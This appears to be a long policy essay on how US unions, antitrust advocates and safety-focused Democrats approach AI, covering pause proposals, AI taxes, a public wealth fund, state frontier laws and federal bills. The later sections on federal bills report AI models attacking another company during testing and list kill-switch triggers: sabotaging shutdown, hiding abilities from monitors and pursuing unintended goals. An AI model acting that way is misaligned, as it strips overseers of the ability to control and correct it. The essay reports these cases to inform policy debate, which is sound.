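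Some on the left of the movement think this is a mistake. In Portside's *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026), the organizer Stephen Lerner argued that unions must choose now whether to oppose the technology companies. Jacobin suggested an easier course. Because the public has turned against AI and the companies need the trades, construction unions could demand safety measures, job protection and a share of the profits in return for their work. That could lead to better data centers and perhaps help other unions' members, but it would also give the construction unions even more reason to want construction to continue.

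### The unions closest to a pause

National Nurses United came close to endorsing a pause in April 2026, when it backed the Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez data center moratorium. The union's *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) told members of Congress that the bill "would enact a pause on A.I. development". This overstates the bill, which would leave training legal. Still, the union seems to want something like a pause. It hoped the moratorium would last until AI is "proven safe and effective", and it mentioned risks to the future of humanity.

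Most of the nurses' complaints concern hospitals. In a fact sheet, their union says that at least 15 hospital systems use Palantir software for tasks such as allocating beds and scheduling staff, and it expects these tools to reduce staffing. Mills Rodrigo found that even this union accepts that AI could help nurses, but it objects to how hospitals have used the technology. The American Association of University Professors has also endorsed the moratorium. In a direct reply to the building trades' argument, it rejected "the false choice between good union jobs and democratic oversight of technology".

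The AFT, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO's own Tech Institute have signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which would prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. The declaration, published in March, also opposes AI designed to improve itself autonomously. Part of the AFL-CIO had therefore backed a stronger limit on development than delegates adopted at the convention three months later. The declaration does not require a general pause, so a company could keep building better models until they approached superintelligence. When Sanders and Casar announced their bill in September, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders named no union among the bill's supporters.

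Actors have focused on the threat of AI copying them. In a statement at the Minneapolis convention, *SAG-AFTRA ‘On The Threat Of AI In The Workplace’* (2026), the union warned workers whose voices, images or data could train systems that "may one day replace or undercut" them. Actors and screenwriters struck in 2023, partly to stop studios from using AI to imitate their likenesses or writing without paying them. Contracts can address this problem quite well, since the studio that hires an actor is also the one likely to copy the actor's face.

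Most other unions have asked for limits on particular uses. Shawn Fain of the United Auto Workers wants a fair share of the profits and a 32-hour week, which would spread the remaining work among more people. AFSCME, the main union of state and local government employees, addressed the problem of public budgets at its August convention. The union's *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2026) accuses officials who face budget shortfalls of using AI as an excuse to cut services, eliminate jobs and outsource work.

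The AFT moved the furthest in 2026. In 2025 it had partnered with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to launch a $23 million academy that trains teachers in AI, and in June 2026 Weingarten told NOTUS that "AI is here to stay". The AFT's July resolution promoted the academy but also called for bargaining rights, environmental limits and a "tech tax". By September, Weingarten was saying in VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’* that warnings of rogue agents extinguishing humanity were "no longer the stuff of science fiction". In December she asked for the pause.

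Weingarten's call is therefore the statement of a union president and does not carry the authority of a convention vote. It also leaves open who would decide which frontier systems pose catastrophic risks. If the companies decide, very little might stop. If a regulator must clear every new model first, her proposal would be close to the Sanders–Casar bill. Arria (2026) reported in *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* that some union leaders who had embraced the technology faced opposition from the rank and file.

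### Has AI caused mass job losses?

The heads of AI companies have themselves predicted severe job losses. Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned in 2025 that AI could push unemployment up to 20 percent. Nothing like that had happened by mid-2026, and unemployment was below 5 percent in May. NOTUS reported from the Minneapolis convention that, according to economists, AI had not yet caused significant job losses or wage changes, although widespread changes could come soon.

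Job losses in one industry can be hard to see in national figures, especially when employers shrink through *attrition*, which means not replacing people who leave rather than laying workers off. The unions' most detailed example comes from Kroger supermarkets in the Dallas area, where the United Food and Commercial Workers had 12,800 members in 110 stores in 2018. By June 2026 it had 8,900, who worked 3 million fewer hours. Kroger uses an AI product to track how shoppers move through its stores, and the union says the company has cut employees' hours to match the busiest times in each section.

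That is a loss of 3,900 union members, or 30 percent, which is more than the 2,950 construction and permanent on-site jobs expected from the Michigan project. But the figures don't show how much of the loss AI caused. Self-checkout, online shopping and competition from other stores could also have reduced the hours. A better test would compare these stores with similar ones that never used the software. The count also starts four years before ChatGPT's release, and a pause would not have affected the stores' software, which tracks shoppers and is very different from a frontier model.

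Employers can also blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway. Mills Rodrigo noted that companies have begun using AI to justify lower labor costs whether or not it can do the work, much as AFSCME says public officials do. If AI is only an excuse, halting AI research won't help the workers who lose their jobs, but a contract that limits layoffs will.

### Casar's tax and public jobs

A month before the pause bill, Casar introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act for workers who lose their jobs to AI (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). The bill, which he sponsors with Representatives Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs, would tax large AI companies and use the money to create jobs in fields such as construction, child care and elder care. A new Work Protection Administration would pay for these jobs through grants to states, cities,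 unions and others. The AFT and AFSCME support the bill.

The bill, a response to layoffs, would tax an AI company on its AI revenue or on the value of the *tokens* it sells, whichever is higher. It would not charge companies for each layoff. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and companies often charge by the token. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may have no seller to tax, so a company that uses one to cut its workforce costs would pay the tax itself. The tax rate would rise with unemployment.

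An AI company would owe the same tax whether its customers used the product to fire clerks or to look for new drugs. The tax could therefore raise a great deal even if AI replaces few workers, as long as AI products sell well as tools for people who keep their jobs. The computer scientist Serena Booth, who supports the bill, said instead that the tax would raise little revenue if Silicon Valley is wrong about AI replacing millions of jobs.

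Suppose, using invented numbers, that the companies sell $200 billion of AI a year, the tax is 5 percent and each public job costs $100,000. The tax would raise $10 billion and pay for 100,000 jobs. If AI then put two million people out of work and the tax rate doubled to 10 percent, the program could hire 200,000 of them. Hiring all two million would cost $200 billion, equal to the companies' entire sales. AI that could replace two million people would probably sell for much more than that, so the tax might raise more as job losses grew. But the program would still need either very large AI revenues or a high tax rate.

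The tax would also make automation a little less attractive. Casar argues that big companies now get a tax break when they automate a job, and that his tax would help offset it. That could slow sales of AI, but a company willing to pay the tax could still train any model it wanted.

### Why unions bargain over deployment

A union's strongest leverage is its members' ability to stop working, which they can use only against their own employer. Nurses can strike against a hospital that installs bad software, but not against OpenAI. Most union members work for companies that buy AI, so their unions have far more influence over how employers introduce it than over how developers build it.

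Bargaining also helps members sooner than a pause would. A contract signed this year can give a hotel worker six months' notice and severance pay. A pause on frontier development would leave existing models in use, and employers may need years to work out everything those models can replace, so unions would still have to bargain over them. Even if a union managed to win a pause, it would have used its own political influence to benefit everyone, including people who pay no dues.

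These are good reasons to put deployment first, but development is still a union's business. The Minneapolis convention took positions on ceasefires abroad, the Equal Rights Amendment and a boycott of Target, so the federation could also take one on superintelligence. Weingarten told NOTUS that unions cover only about 10 percent of American workers, so bargaining alone leaves out nearly everyone and unions need legislation too.

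Union leaders could support a pause to help them bargain, even if they don't believe that AI might kill everyone. Contracts typically last several years, and AI now changes within months. Booker, whose members build data centers, told NOTUS that he didn't think "anybody's on track with the development of technology". If frontier models stopped improving for a while, a union could learn what its members' employers were using and negotiate terms that would still make sense when the contract expired.

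The building trades would still have to accept the risk of less work. Casar's jobs program might replace that work, because it would pay for housing and infrastructure, which need electricians and laborers as much as data centers do. But the program and the pause are in separate bills, so a construction union that supported the pause would have no guarantee of getting the replacement work.

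## The anti-monopoly wing: break up or share corporate power

The anti-monopoly wing objects to the size of the AI companies and to who owns them, and Casar's jobs tax would change neither. Its leading politician is Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, and its most admired regulator is Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an antitrust agency, under President Biden. The writer Matt Stoller and groups such as the Open Markets Institute, the American Economic Liberties Project and the AI Now Institute supply many of its ideas.

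### Who owns the chips, clouds and models

A chatbot depends on several kinds of business. Nvidia designs most of the chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the largest cloud services, which rent out the computers in their data centers. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) describes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the dominant model builders. Smaller companies pay for access to their models and build products on them. Google works at all these levels, and it can also offer its model to anyone who uses its search engine.

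A company that controls one level of the AI industry can use that control to win at another. Suppose a startup sells a tool for lawyers that runs on a big developer's model, and the developer launches a competing one. The developer could charge the startup more or slow its service, and the startup would have only a couple of other suppliers to turn to.

The wing thinks this power is harmful regardless of what the models can do. In a June 2026 speech to the Open Markets Institute, Sen. Elizabeth Warren said that a handful of chief executives already dictate what people watch and which doctors they see, "and, as AI sweeps in, maybe what your future job looks like" (Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren, *Warren Calls on Congress and Antitrust Enforcers to Take on Corporate Power*, 2026). Some progressives doubt the warnings about superintelligence altogether, and others give them lower priority.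 Fortune (2023) reported that Khan, who was then running the FTC, saw a more immediate risk in AI benefiting only a few powerful companies than in AI overpowering its creators.

A company's lead in AI models may not last. Training the world's best model is very expensive, but matching it six months later can be cheap, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed when it caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Data centers, chip designs and a billion existing customers are much harder to copy, which is why the anti-monopoly wing's remedies focus on the links between businesses.

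### Splitting companies and reviewing their deals

The most drastic antitrust remedy is *structural separation*, which forbids a company to own two kinds of business when owning both creates a conflict of interest. In her June speech, Sen. Elizabeth Warren asked Congress to require it for companies that own several stages of production. In February 2024, she wanted to bar the Google, Microsoft and Amazon cloud services from operating large language models (Sen. Elizabeth Warren's office, 2024). She cited IBM as a precedent. The government made it sell its hardware and software separately in 1968, and she credited that decision with the growth of American software firms.

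Under Warren's rule, Amazon could rent computers to every model developer but would have no model of its own to favor. The AI Now Institute suggests similar rules for other parts of the AI industry, such as keeping model companies out of related AI markets or stopping chip designers from investing in AI developers. Ramzanali and Wheeler prefer a rule that would not break up the companies but would forbid them to discriminate unfairly in price, speed or quality against startups that depend on them. That would be less disruptive but harder to enforce, because a regulator would have to work out whether sabotage or heavy demand had slowed a startup's service.

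Merger review is supposed to stop companies from buying their future rivals. AI companies have found a way around it that the industry calls a *reverse acqui-hire*. A large company licenses a startup's technology and hires its best people without buying the startup, which survives but loses the staff who made it a competitor. In February 2026, Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren, Ron Wyden and Richard Blumenthal asked federal regulators to investigate such deals by Meta, Google and Nvidia. *Warren, Wyden, Blumenthal Call on Federal Regulators to Investigate Meta, Google, NVIDIA* (2026), from Warren's office, calls them "de facto" mergers. AI Now also wants closer scrutiny of partnerships, along with clear rules set in advance, because antitrust lawsuits usually begin after the damage is done.

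Antitrust lawsuits also need sympathetic judges to succeed. Warren complained in June that judges appointed by both parties had let bad mergers through, including a Biden appointee who allowed Microsoft to buy the game company Activision.

These remedies could speed up frontier AI development. Warren expects technology companies to argue that antitrust would help China, and she answers that "competition is essential for innovation". If she is right, breaking up the leaders would produce more companies racing to build better models, and each would have a reason to skimp on safety testing to release before its rivals. The remedies could also slow development, because a model company that lost its parent's cash and cheap computing might not be able to afford the largest training runs. Either effect would matter in an antitrust case only if it also reduced competition.

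### Taxing AI companies and data centers

In *Why We Need to Tax AI*, Warren (2026) also proposed a tax on the energy that data centers use, alongside a wealth tax and higher corporate taxes. The money would help pay for universal health care, free education and a jobs guarantee. Like Casar, she objected to the tax break for automation, and she added that employers have to pay payroll tax on their workers. Energy use is easy to measure, and taxing it would reward companies that get more work out of each kilowatt-hour.

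Wyden's Democratic staff on the Senate Finance Committee proposed a different tax in August. Their *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) would end several tax breaks for new data centers, including the immediate deduction of the full cost of equipment. It would also charge operators a low single-digit percentage of their data centers' gross receipts, with a discount for most operators based on equipment they installed before 2024. At 3 percent, an operator with $1 billion in receipts would owe $30 million, or $24 million if a fifth of its assets were that old.

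Google can run its own model in its own data center without selling anything to anyone, so there may be no receipts to tax. For the largest companies, the staff would calculate a minimum figure from the data center's costs plus a typical profit. They have also planned for data centers in space.

Neither tax is meant to stop the industry. Warren wants a "reasonable" rate that keeps the country competitive, and the staff paper says its proposals "will not end data center development". By the paper's estimate, the biggest companies will spend about $700 billion on data centers this year, so a tax of a few percent would raise money without changing many decisions about what to train.

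### Sanders's plan to take half

Sanders would go much further and make the public a co-owner of the big AI companies. His June 2026 New York Times essay, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, argues that the companies owe the public a share of the wealth because they built AI from humanity's books, art, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment. Two law professors, Bearer-Friend and Polcz, came up with the idea of collecting that share as a tax paid in stock, and they defend it in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*.

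Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centers, AI computing equipment, large models or advanced robotics. That would include Nvidia as well as OpenAI. Each company would pay a one-time tax in new shares. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to issue another 100 to the Treasury. The existing owners would keep all their shares but own half as much of the company. The public would receive half of every class of shares, so a founder could not keep control through special shares with extra votes.

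The bill would give a company with other businesses 90 days to separate them from its AI business. This breakup differs from the one Warren proposed in 2024. The bill counts data centers, chips and models as parts of a single AI business, so Google would have to split its AI from its search engine but could keep its cloud and its models together.

Seven commissioners would manage the public's shares. The president would choose them from lists from congressional leaders, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. They would vote the shares and put representatives on each company's board. Those representatives could place worker welfare, public safety and other public goals above profit, and the bill would protect them from lawsuits for doing so. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any shareholder proposal that needs a majority, but it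 could not pass one alone.

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5 percent of the fund each year would give every American more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5 percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, but finding that much cash could be hard. If it all came from dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year, because private shareholders would receive as much as the public, and many of the companies are still spending heavily to grow. Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest that the fund could also sell some shares or borrow against them.

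The bill could also slow AI development, because whenever a company issued more shares, it would have to give the public an equal number for free. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, half of it publicly owned, and new investors buy $10 billion of shares. The public would still own half of the company, now worth $110 billion, so its stake would rise to $55 billion, while the old private owners' stake would fall from $50 billion to $45 billion. AI companies raise huge sums by selling shares and also pay their staff with them, so this rule would make rapid growth much more expensive for their owners and encourage the companies to borrow instead.

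Fortune (2026) reported that Sanders had no official cosponsors when he introduced the bill. But President Trump has also said he is interested in government stakes in AI companies, and his administration had already taken 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) note in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that the Intel stake is now worth five times what the government paid. They defend public ownership as a way for citizens to influence AI, but complain that Trump's deals have involved almost no public debate. According to Bearer-Friend and Polcz, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Sanders that he accepted some public ownership, though not 50 percent, and then began discussing a voluntary version with Trump. The two professors expect such deals to trade nonvoting shares for looser regulation.

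When he introduced the bill, Sanders said that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". The commission could try to do that at one company. But the bill bars the commission from using its votes in ways that coordinate how rival companies compete, and a joint halt at OpenAI and Anthropic would probably break that rule. The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the rule when the public's representatives on every board have the same goals. If the rule were enforced, the commission would have to slow the companies one at a time, and each would fall behind the others. A general halt would still need a law like the pause bill that Sanders introduced three months later.

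### No rescue if the bubble bursts

Warren thinks the AI industry may slow down on its own, with painful results. In an April speech, published by the Senate Banking Committee as *Warren Remarks at Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator Event* (2026), she said that AI companies would need about $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 to justify their investments, roughly 100 times the $20 billion she said they took in during 2025. Much of the investment relies on debt, some of it from private funds that disclose little, so a few disappointing quarters could spread losses to banks and pension savers. She accused the companies of already lobbying for public money in case things go wrong.

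Expecting a rescue can make a crash more likely. If lenders believe Washington will repay them, they will lend more, at lower interest, to companies that should not be borrowing. A firm promise not to help is meant to make lenders careful now.

Casar and Maxine Waters asked for that promise in the resolution they introduced on October 29, 2026. According to the Congressional Progressive Caucus's summary, the resolution opposes emergency loans or cash for insolvent AI companies and says they should go through ordinary bankruptcy. Executives who took illegal or reckless risks should lose their severance packages, answer for those risks in court, and return ill-gotten gains, including mansions, planes and yachts. Federal help would go instead to unemployment insurance, housing, pensions and new jobs. This liability covers ruining a company, not harm caused by its AI models.

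Their cosponsors included the progressives Pramila Jayapal of Washington and Rashida Tlaib of Michigan, and Chris Deluzio of Pennsylvania. Thirteen organizations endorsed the resolution, including the American Economic Liberties Project, the American Federation of Teachers, the activist network Indivisible and the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause. An antitrust group and a group that wants to pause AI could therefore work together on bailouts without either adopting the other's main demand.

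The resolution only urges the government to act, and a future Congress facing a crash could ignore it. Following it might also strengthen the companies the wing most dislikes. If OpenAI went bankrupt, its creditors would want to sell its models and computers to the highest bidder, and the likely bidders would include Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Without strict merger review, refusing bailouts could leave fewer companies owning AI models and computers. A crash would not make frontier AI safe either, since the surviving companies could resume training as soon as they had the money.

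### Would licensing or a pause protect the leaders?

Anti-monopoly thinkers tend to distrust regulation that an industry's leaders request. Altman proposed a licensing agency for powerful models to a Senate panel in 2023. The next year, Khan said that people should be "very wary of these national champion arguments", as Fortune (2024) reported. She was referring to the argument that a government should protect its biggest companies so that they can beat foreign ones. Khan was defending open competition in general, not discussing a pause, but the same reasoning makes the wing suspicious of any rule that a few large companies help to write.

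Licensing can favor those companies because it is expensive. Suppose approval costs $50 million per model. A company with billions in revenue could easily pay that, but a startup that has raised $100 million would have to spend half of it before making a sale. The leading companies would also employ many of the experts a regulator needs, so the official tests might resemble their existing practices. Congress could exempt small developers, as Sanders's fund does with its $200 million threshold. That would reduce the burden on startups but not the leading companies' influence over the tests.

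A pause has a different weakness, which is that it might well raise the leading AI companies' profits. If nobody may build a better model, the companies with today's best models keep their customers and save the billions they would have spent on successors. Competitors who privately agreed to stop improving their products would risk an antitrust case, but a pause law would require them to stop.

Supporters of a pause can reply that it would bind the leading companies most, because a limit set at today's frontier would let the others keep improving until they reached it. If the best model scores 100 on some measure of ability, a rival's scores 80, and both companies normally gain 20 points a year, the rival never catches up. With a ceiling of 100, it catches up in a year, and the two must then compete on price and service.

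I find no way around the fact that this reply depends on the wording of the law.

A law that froze every developer at the level of its own best model would preserve the 20-point gap. A ban on all large training runs would do the same, since the rival needs one to catch up. A cap on ability would close the gap, but regulators would need a reliable way to measure ability.

Even then, the rival would not gain a cloud service or a search engine, so the anti-monopoly wing would still want separation and merger review. A pause could make both more effective, because antitrust cases take years and a pause could give a court time to decide one before a new generation of models changed the market.

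### The public as a shareholder

Sanders's fund conflicts with his own pause. He promised in his June essay that if the AI companies keep growing, "the benefits to the American people will grow along with it". But if a pause cut the companies' value by 30 percent, many voters would notice that their annual payment of roughly $1,000 had fallen by about $300, or $1,200 for a family of four.

Critics on both left and right have raised this problem. Nolan, writing from the labor left, argues in *An AI-Funded Sovereign Wealth Fund Is Dangerous* that the fund would teach people to think as investors rather than citizens, which would give them a reason to overlook lost jobs and even the danger of superintelligence. Kimball (2026), writing from the right, objects in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that the government would have an incentive never to let the companies fail.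 The bill forbids using the fund's money for a bailout, but Congress could find the money elsewhere.

Nathan Sanders (not the senator) and Schneier (2026) cite Norway as a warning in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, arguing that its large public holdings in oil companies have not made those companies greener and that the government's dependence on them has held back climate policy. They would rather tax AI and have public institutions build a competing model, as Switzerland has done with Apertus. Apertus is unusually transparent but much weaker than the leading commercial systems. But Norway's dependence comes largely from oil taxes and the state's direct share of oil fields, so taxing an industry can also make a government want that industry to grow.

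The bill's defenders can argue that the public's representatives on company boards should be more cautious than the other directors, because the public would own half the profits and bear nearly all of the danger. Private shareholders collect the profits from a risky model while the rest of the world bears most of the danger. This is a good argument that the fund would improve the companies' decisions. But Congress and the voters would decide on a pause, and most of them now have little money at stake. Warren noted in June that the richest tenth of households own almost 90 percent of stock market wealth. The fund would give everyone else a financial reason to oppose a pause.

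A tax on data center energy would create a weaker conflict than shares would. Share prices depend on the profits investors expect from future models, so they could fall the day Congress passed a pause. Revenue from the energy tax would depend on the computing companies do now, and existing models would still be running during a pause.

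## Safety-focused legislators: disclosure, testing and licensing

The five Democrats behind the country's strongest state laws on frontier AI doubt that government can act fast enough. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (September 2026) called coordinated efforts to pace AI development "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing" a catastrophe. They asked the AI companies to negotiate an agreement among themselves. The legislators' laws make companies publish safety plans and report accidents, but none can stop a company from training a stronger model.

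Some federal proposals from safety-focused Democrats go further and would let officials or judges halt an individual company's work. A company that met the conditions could keep building AI.

### From SB 1047 to the Illinois audits

State senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco made the first major attempt at AI safety legislation in 2024 with SB 1047. According to his campaign's *AI That Benefits Everyone*, the bill would have required companies building the most powerful models to test each model before release, plan for catastrophes such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and accept liability for harm. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

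Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. In a letter quoted in GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill*, he wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also wanted rules to depend on whether people used a system in high-risk settings. Although size is a crude measure of danger, a regulator can know roughly how large a model will be before training ends, while the uses of a general-purpose model become clear only after release.

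In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, which dropped the testing and liability requirements of his earlier bill. Newsom signed it, and Meta called it "a positive step", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. The largest developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office. The law also protects employees who disclose dangers (California Governor's Office, 2025), and the state attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation from companies that don't comply. For a company that takes in $500 million a year, the maximum penalty for one violation equals 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

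In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored a stricter bill, the RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned companies from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the bill only after changing it. *Corporate Democrats Are Foolishly Surrendering the AI Fight* (Heer, 2025) quotes a report that she "completely rewrote" it in language favored by technology interests that had recently held fundraisers for her. Heer is a critic of Hochul, but the result does look much more like California's law. The changes removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

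Illinois then passed a law that also requires outside audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, after it passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, MeriTalk reported. Most of its requirements apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law takes effect in January 2027, and from January 2028 those developers must hire an independent auditor every year. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) found the California, New York and Illinois laws very similar apart from the audit requirement.

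Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the Illinois auditor checks compliance. A company could therefore publish a weak safety plan, follow it and pass. The audit would still catch a company that promised careful testing and then skipped it to meet a launch date.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states' laws have in effect set a national standard, because companies release the same models nationwide. The laws are similar, which makes that standard easier for companies to accept but also means that no state has gone far beyond disclosure.

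Newsom signed two more laws on September 9, the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. SB 813 creates a system of independent verification organizations to assess AI models. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's sponsor, calls the system voluntary in its announcement, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which unregistered auditors may not check compliance with state law. Both laws regulate the people who inspect AI companies, while Illinois requires the companies to hire an inspector.

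OpenAI supported both California laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), while a software trade association warned that California was creating its own standards before national ones existed. The same week, Bores accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat mandatory audits in other states, including Massachusetts, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). If he is right, the company's position is consistent, since a voluntary system places little burden on it.

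Newsom's position had shifted somewhat since 2024. On September 18, he ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules that revived parts of SB 1047, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

### Federal testing without a passing grade

Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut wants the federal government to test frontier models itself. In September 2025, he and Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Their developers would have to join a testing program at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and the model itself on request. A company that released a model without cooperating would owe at least $1 million a day.

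The department would look for signs that a model might escape human control, help an enemy make weapons or deceive the people supervising it. It would then give the developer a report on the risks. But the bill doesn't set a standard that models must meet, so a company that cooperated fully could release its model immediately after receiving an alarming report.

The sponsors of Blumenthal's bill want evidence before they choose permanent rules. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a plan based on what it had learned, including recommendations for licensing. It would also have to propose ways to prevent or manage superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, and the bill mentions nationalization as one possibility. The bill could lead to strict limits, but Congress would have to vote again to impose them.

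### Who could turn a model off

Ted Lieu of California and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced their AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during internal testing. Lieu said that powerful AI systems can "go rogue" or "even resist human intervention", according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). Two weeks later, he asked Congress to pass the bill before the end of the year.

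The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require companies to keep the technical ability to cut off users and shut down their models. It would apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and brought in at least $500 million the previous year. Academic and noncommercial services would be exempt.

The Secretary of Homeland Security decides when to use the switch, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. An order requires a "covered incident", and several kinds of event qualify:

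- a model sabotages an instruction to shut it down;
- it hides its abilities or actions from a monitoring system;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend;
- its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.

The company can ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it must obey in the meantime. It can also appeal to a federal court. Ignoring an order would cost up to $20 million a day.

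Incidents count only if they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning deliberate attempts to find a model's flaws. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, so the company's lawyers could argue that the bill doesn't cover the attack. The government could reply that a test isn't controlled if it breaks into another company. The text is dated July 13, ten days before the bill's introduction, so the drafters may have written the exception before they knew about the attack.

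In an early look at the bill, *AI #179 Part 2*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out another gap. The revenue test uses the previous year's revenue, so a new model isn't covered at first, although he thinks its first day is the most dangerous. He also thought companies could afford the fine. If a model earned $100 million a day, a company would still profit after paying $20 million to keep it running. The attorney general could also ask a judge to enforce the order, which is probably the stronger threat.

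The bill would not stop a company from training a successor to the model it had just shut down, and Moran supports that outcome. "AI is going to keep advancing, and it should," he said in *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

In 2025 Representative Bill Foster of Illinois, a physicist, and Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act, which would make companies build location checks into advanced AI chips covered by export controls. The sponsors want to stop the chips from being smuggled to China. The checks could also help a government enforce a pause, since it would need to know where the chips are.

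### The FRONTIER Act and its emergency orders

Lori Trahan of Massachusetts was the lead Democrat on the FRONTIER Act, the bill that comes closest to a pause. It grew out of the June draft that Lieu's commission rejected, and Trahan and California Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it on the same day as the kill-switch bill. The FRONTIER Act's other Democratic sponsors were Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. As of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending in committee.

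The bill uses the $10^{26}$ threshold and adds duties as companies grow. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must publish a safety plan and undergo a yearly audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and more than $10 billion in spending must also hire an outside organization, licensed by the government, to judge whether its precautions are good enough. The bill does not require a license for any model.

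Precautions are good enough only if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines that risk as a foreseeable chance that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping to make a weapon, committing a serious crime without human oversight, or evading control.

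Suppose a model is expected to bring $40 billion in benefits and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected damage is $100 billion and the model fails. Experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten about a risk like this, so the result under the bill would depend on whose estimate was used.

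Mowshowitz complained that the bill does not require companies to reduce catastrophic risk below any particular level. If the outside organization finds ordinary weaknesses, it prescribes corrections. If it finds an *imminent* catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary may suspend the company's development, release or internal use of the model. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90 days. The secretary can renew a final order only with a new finding of danger, and must lift it once the company meets the conditions or the danger passes. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day.

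An order under the bill could stop one frontier developer for months while its rivals continued. To stop them all, the Commerce Secretary would need to show that each company's model was dangerous. A secretary who wants American companies to beat China might never issue an order, yet the bill would make such orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe. That wording would seem to rule out some of the shutdown orders in Lieu's bill.

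The FRONTIER Act would also prevent states from adding new requirements on disclosure, audits and incident reports, and its summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Wiener's campaign opposes such preemption. States would be giving up laws they can enforce themselves in exchange for a power to halt development that depends on one federal official. The trade may still be worth considering, because none of the three state laws provides such a power.

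### When a license works as a pause

Whether any of these measures could work as a pause depends on what happens when a model looks dangerous.

| Measure | Who judges the danger | What can happen to the model |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Mainly the developer | The company reports the risks and decides whether to release it |
| Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill | Department of Energy | Release stays legal if the company cooperates |
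| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | The secretary can order a shutdown after an incident |
| FRONTIER Act | Outside assessors, then the Commerce Secretary | The secretary can suspend development or use if the risk is imminent |
| Wiener's platform for Congress | Independent verifiers and courts | A court can stop development after repeated, willful violations |

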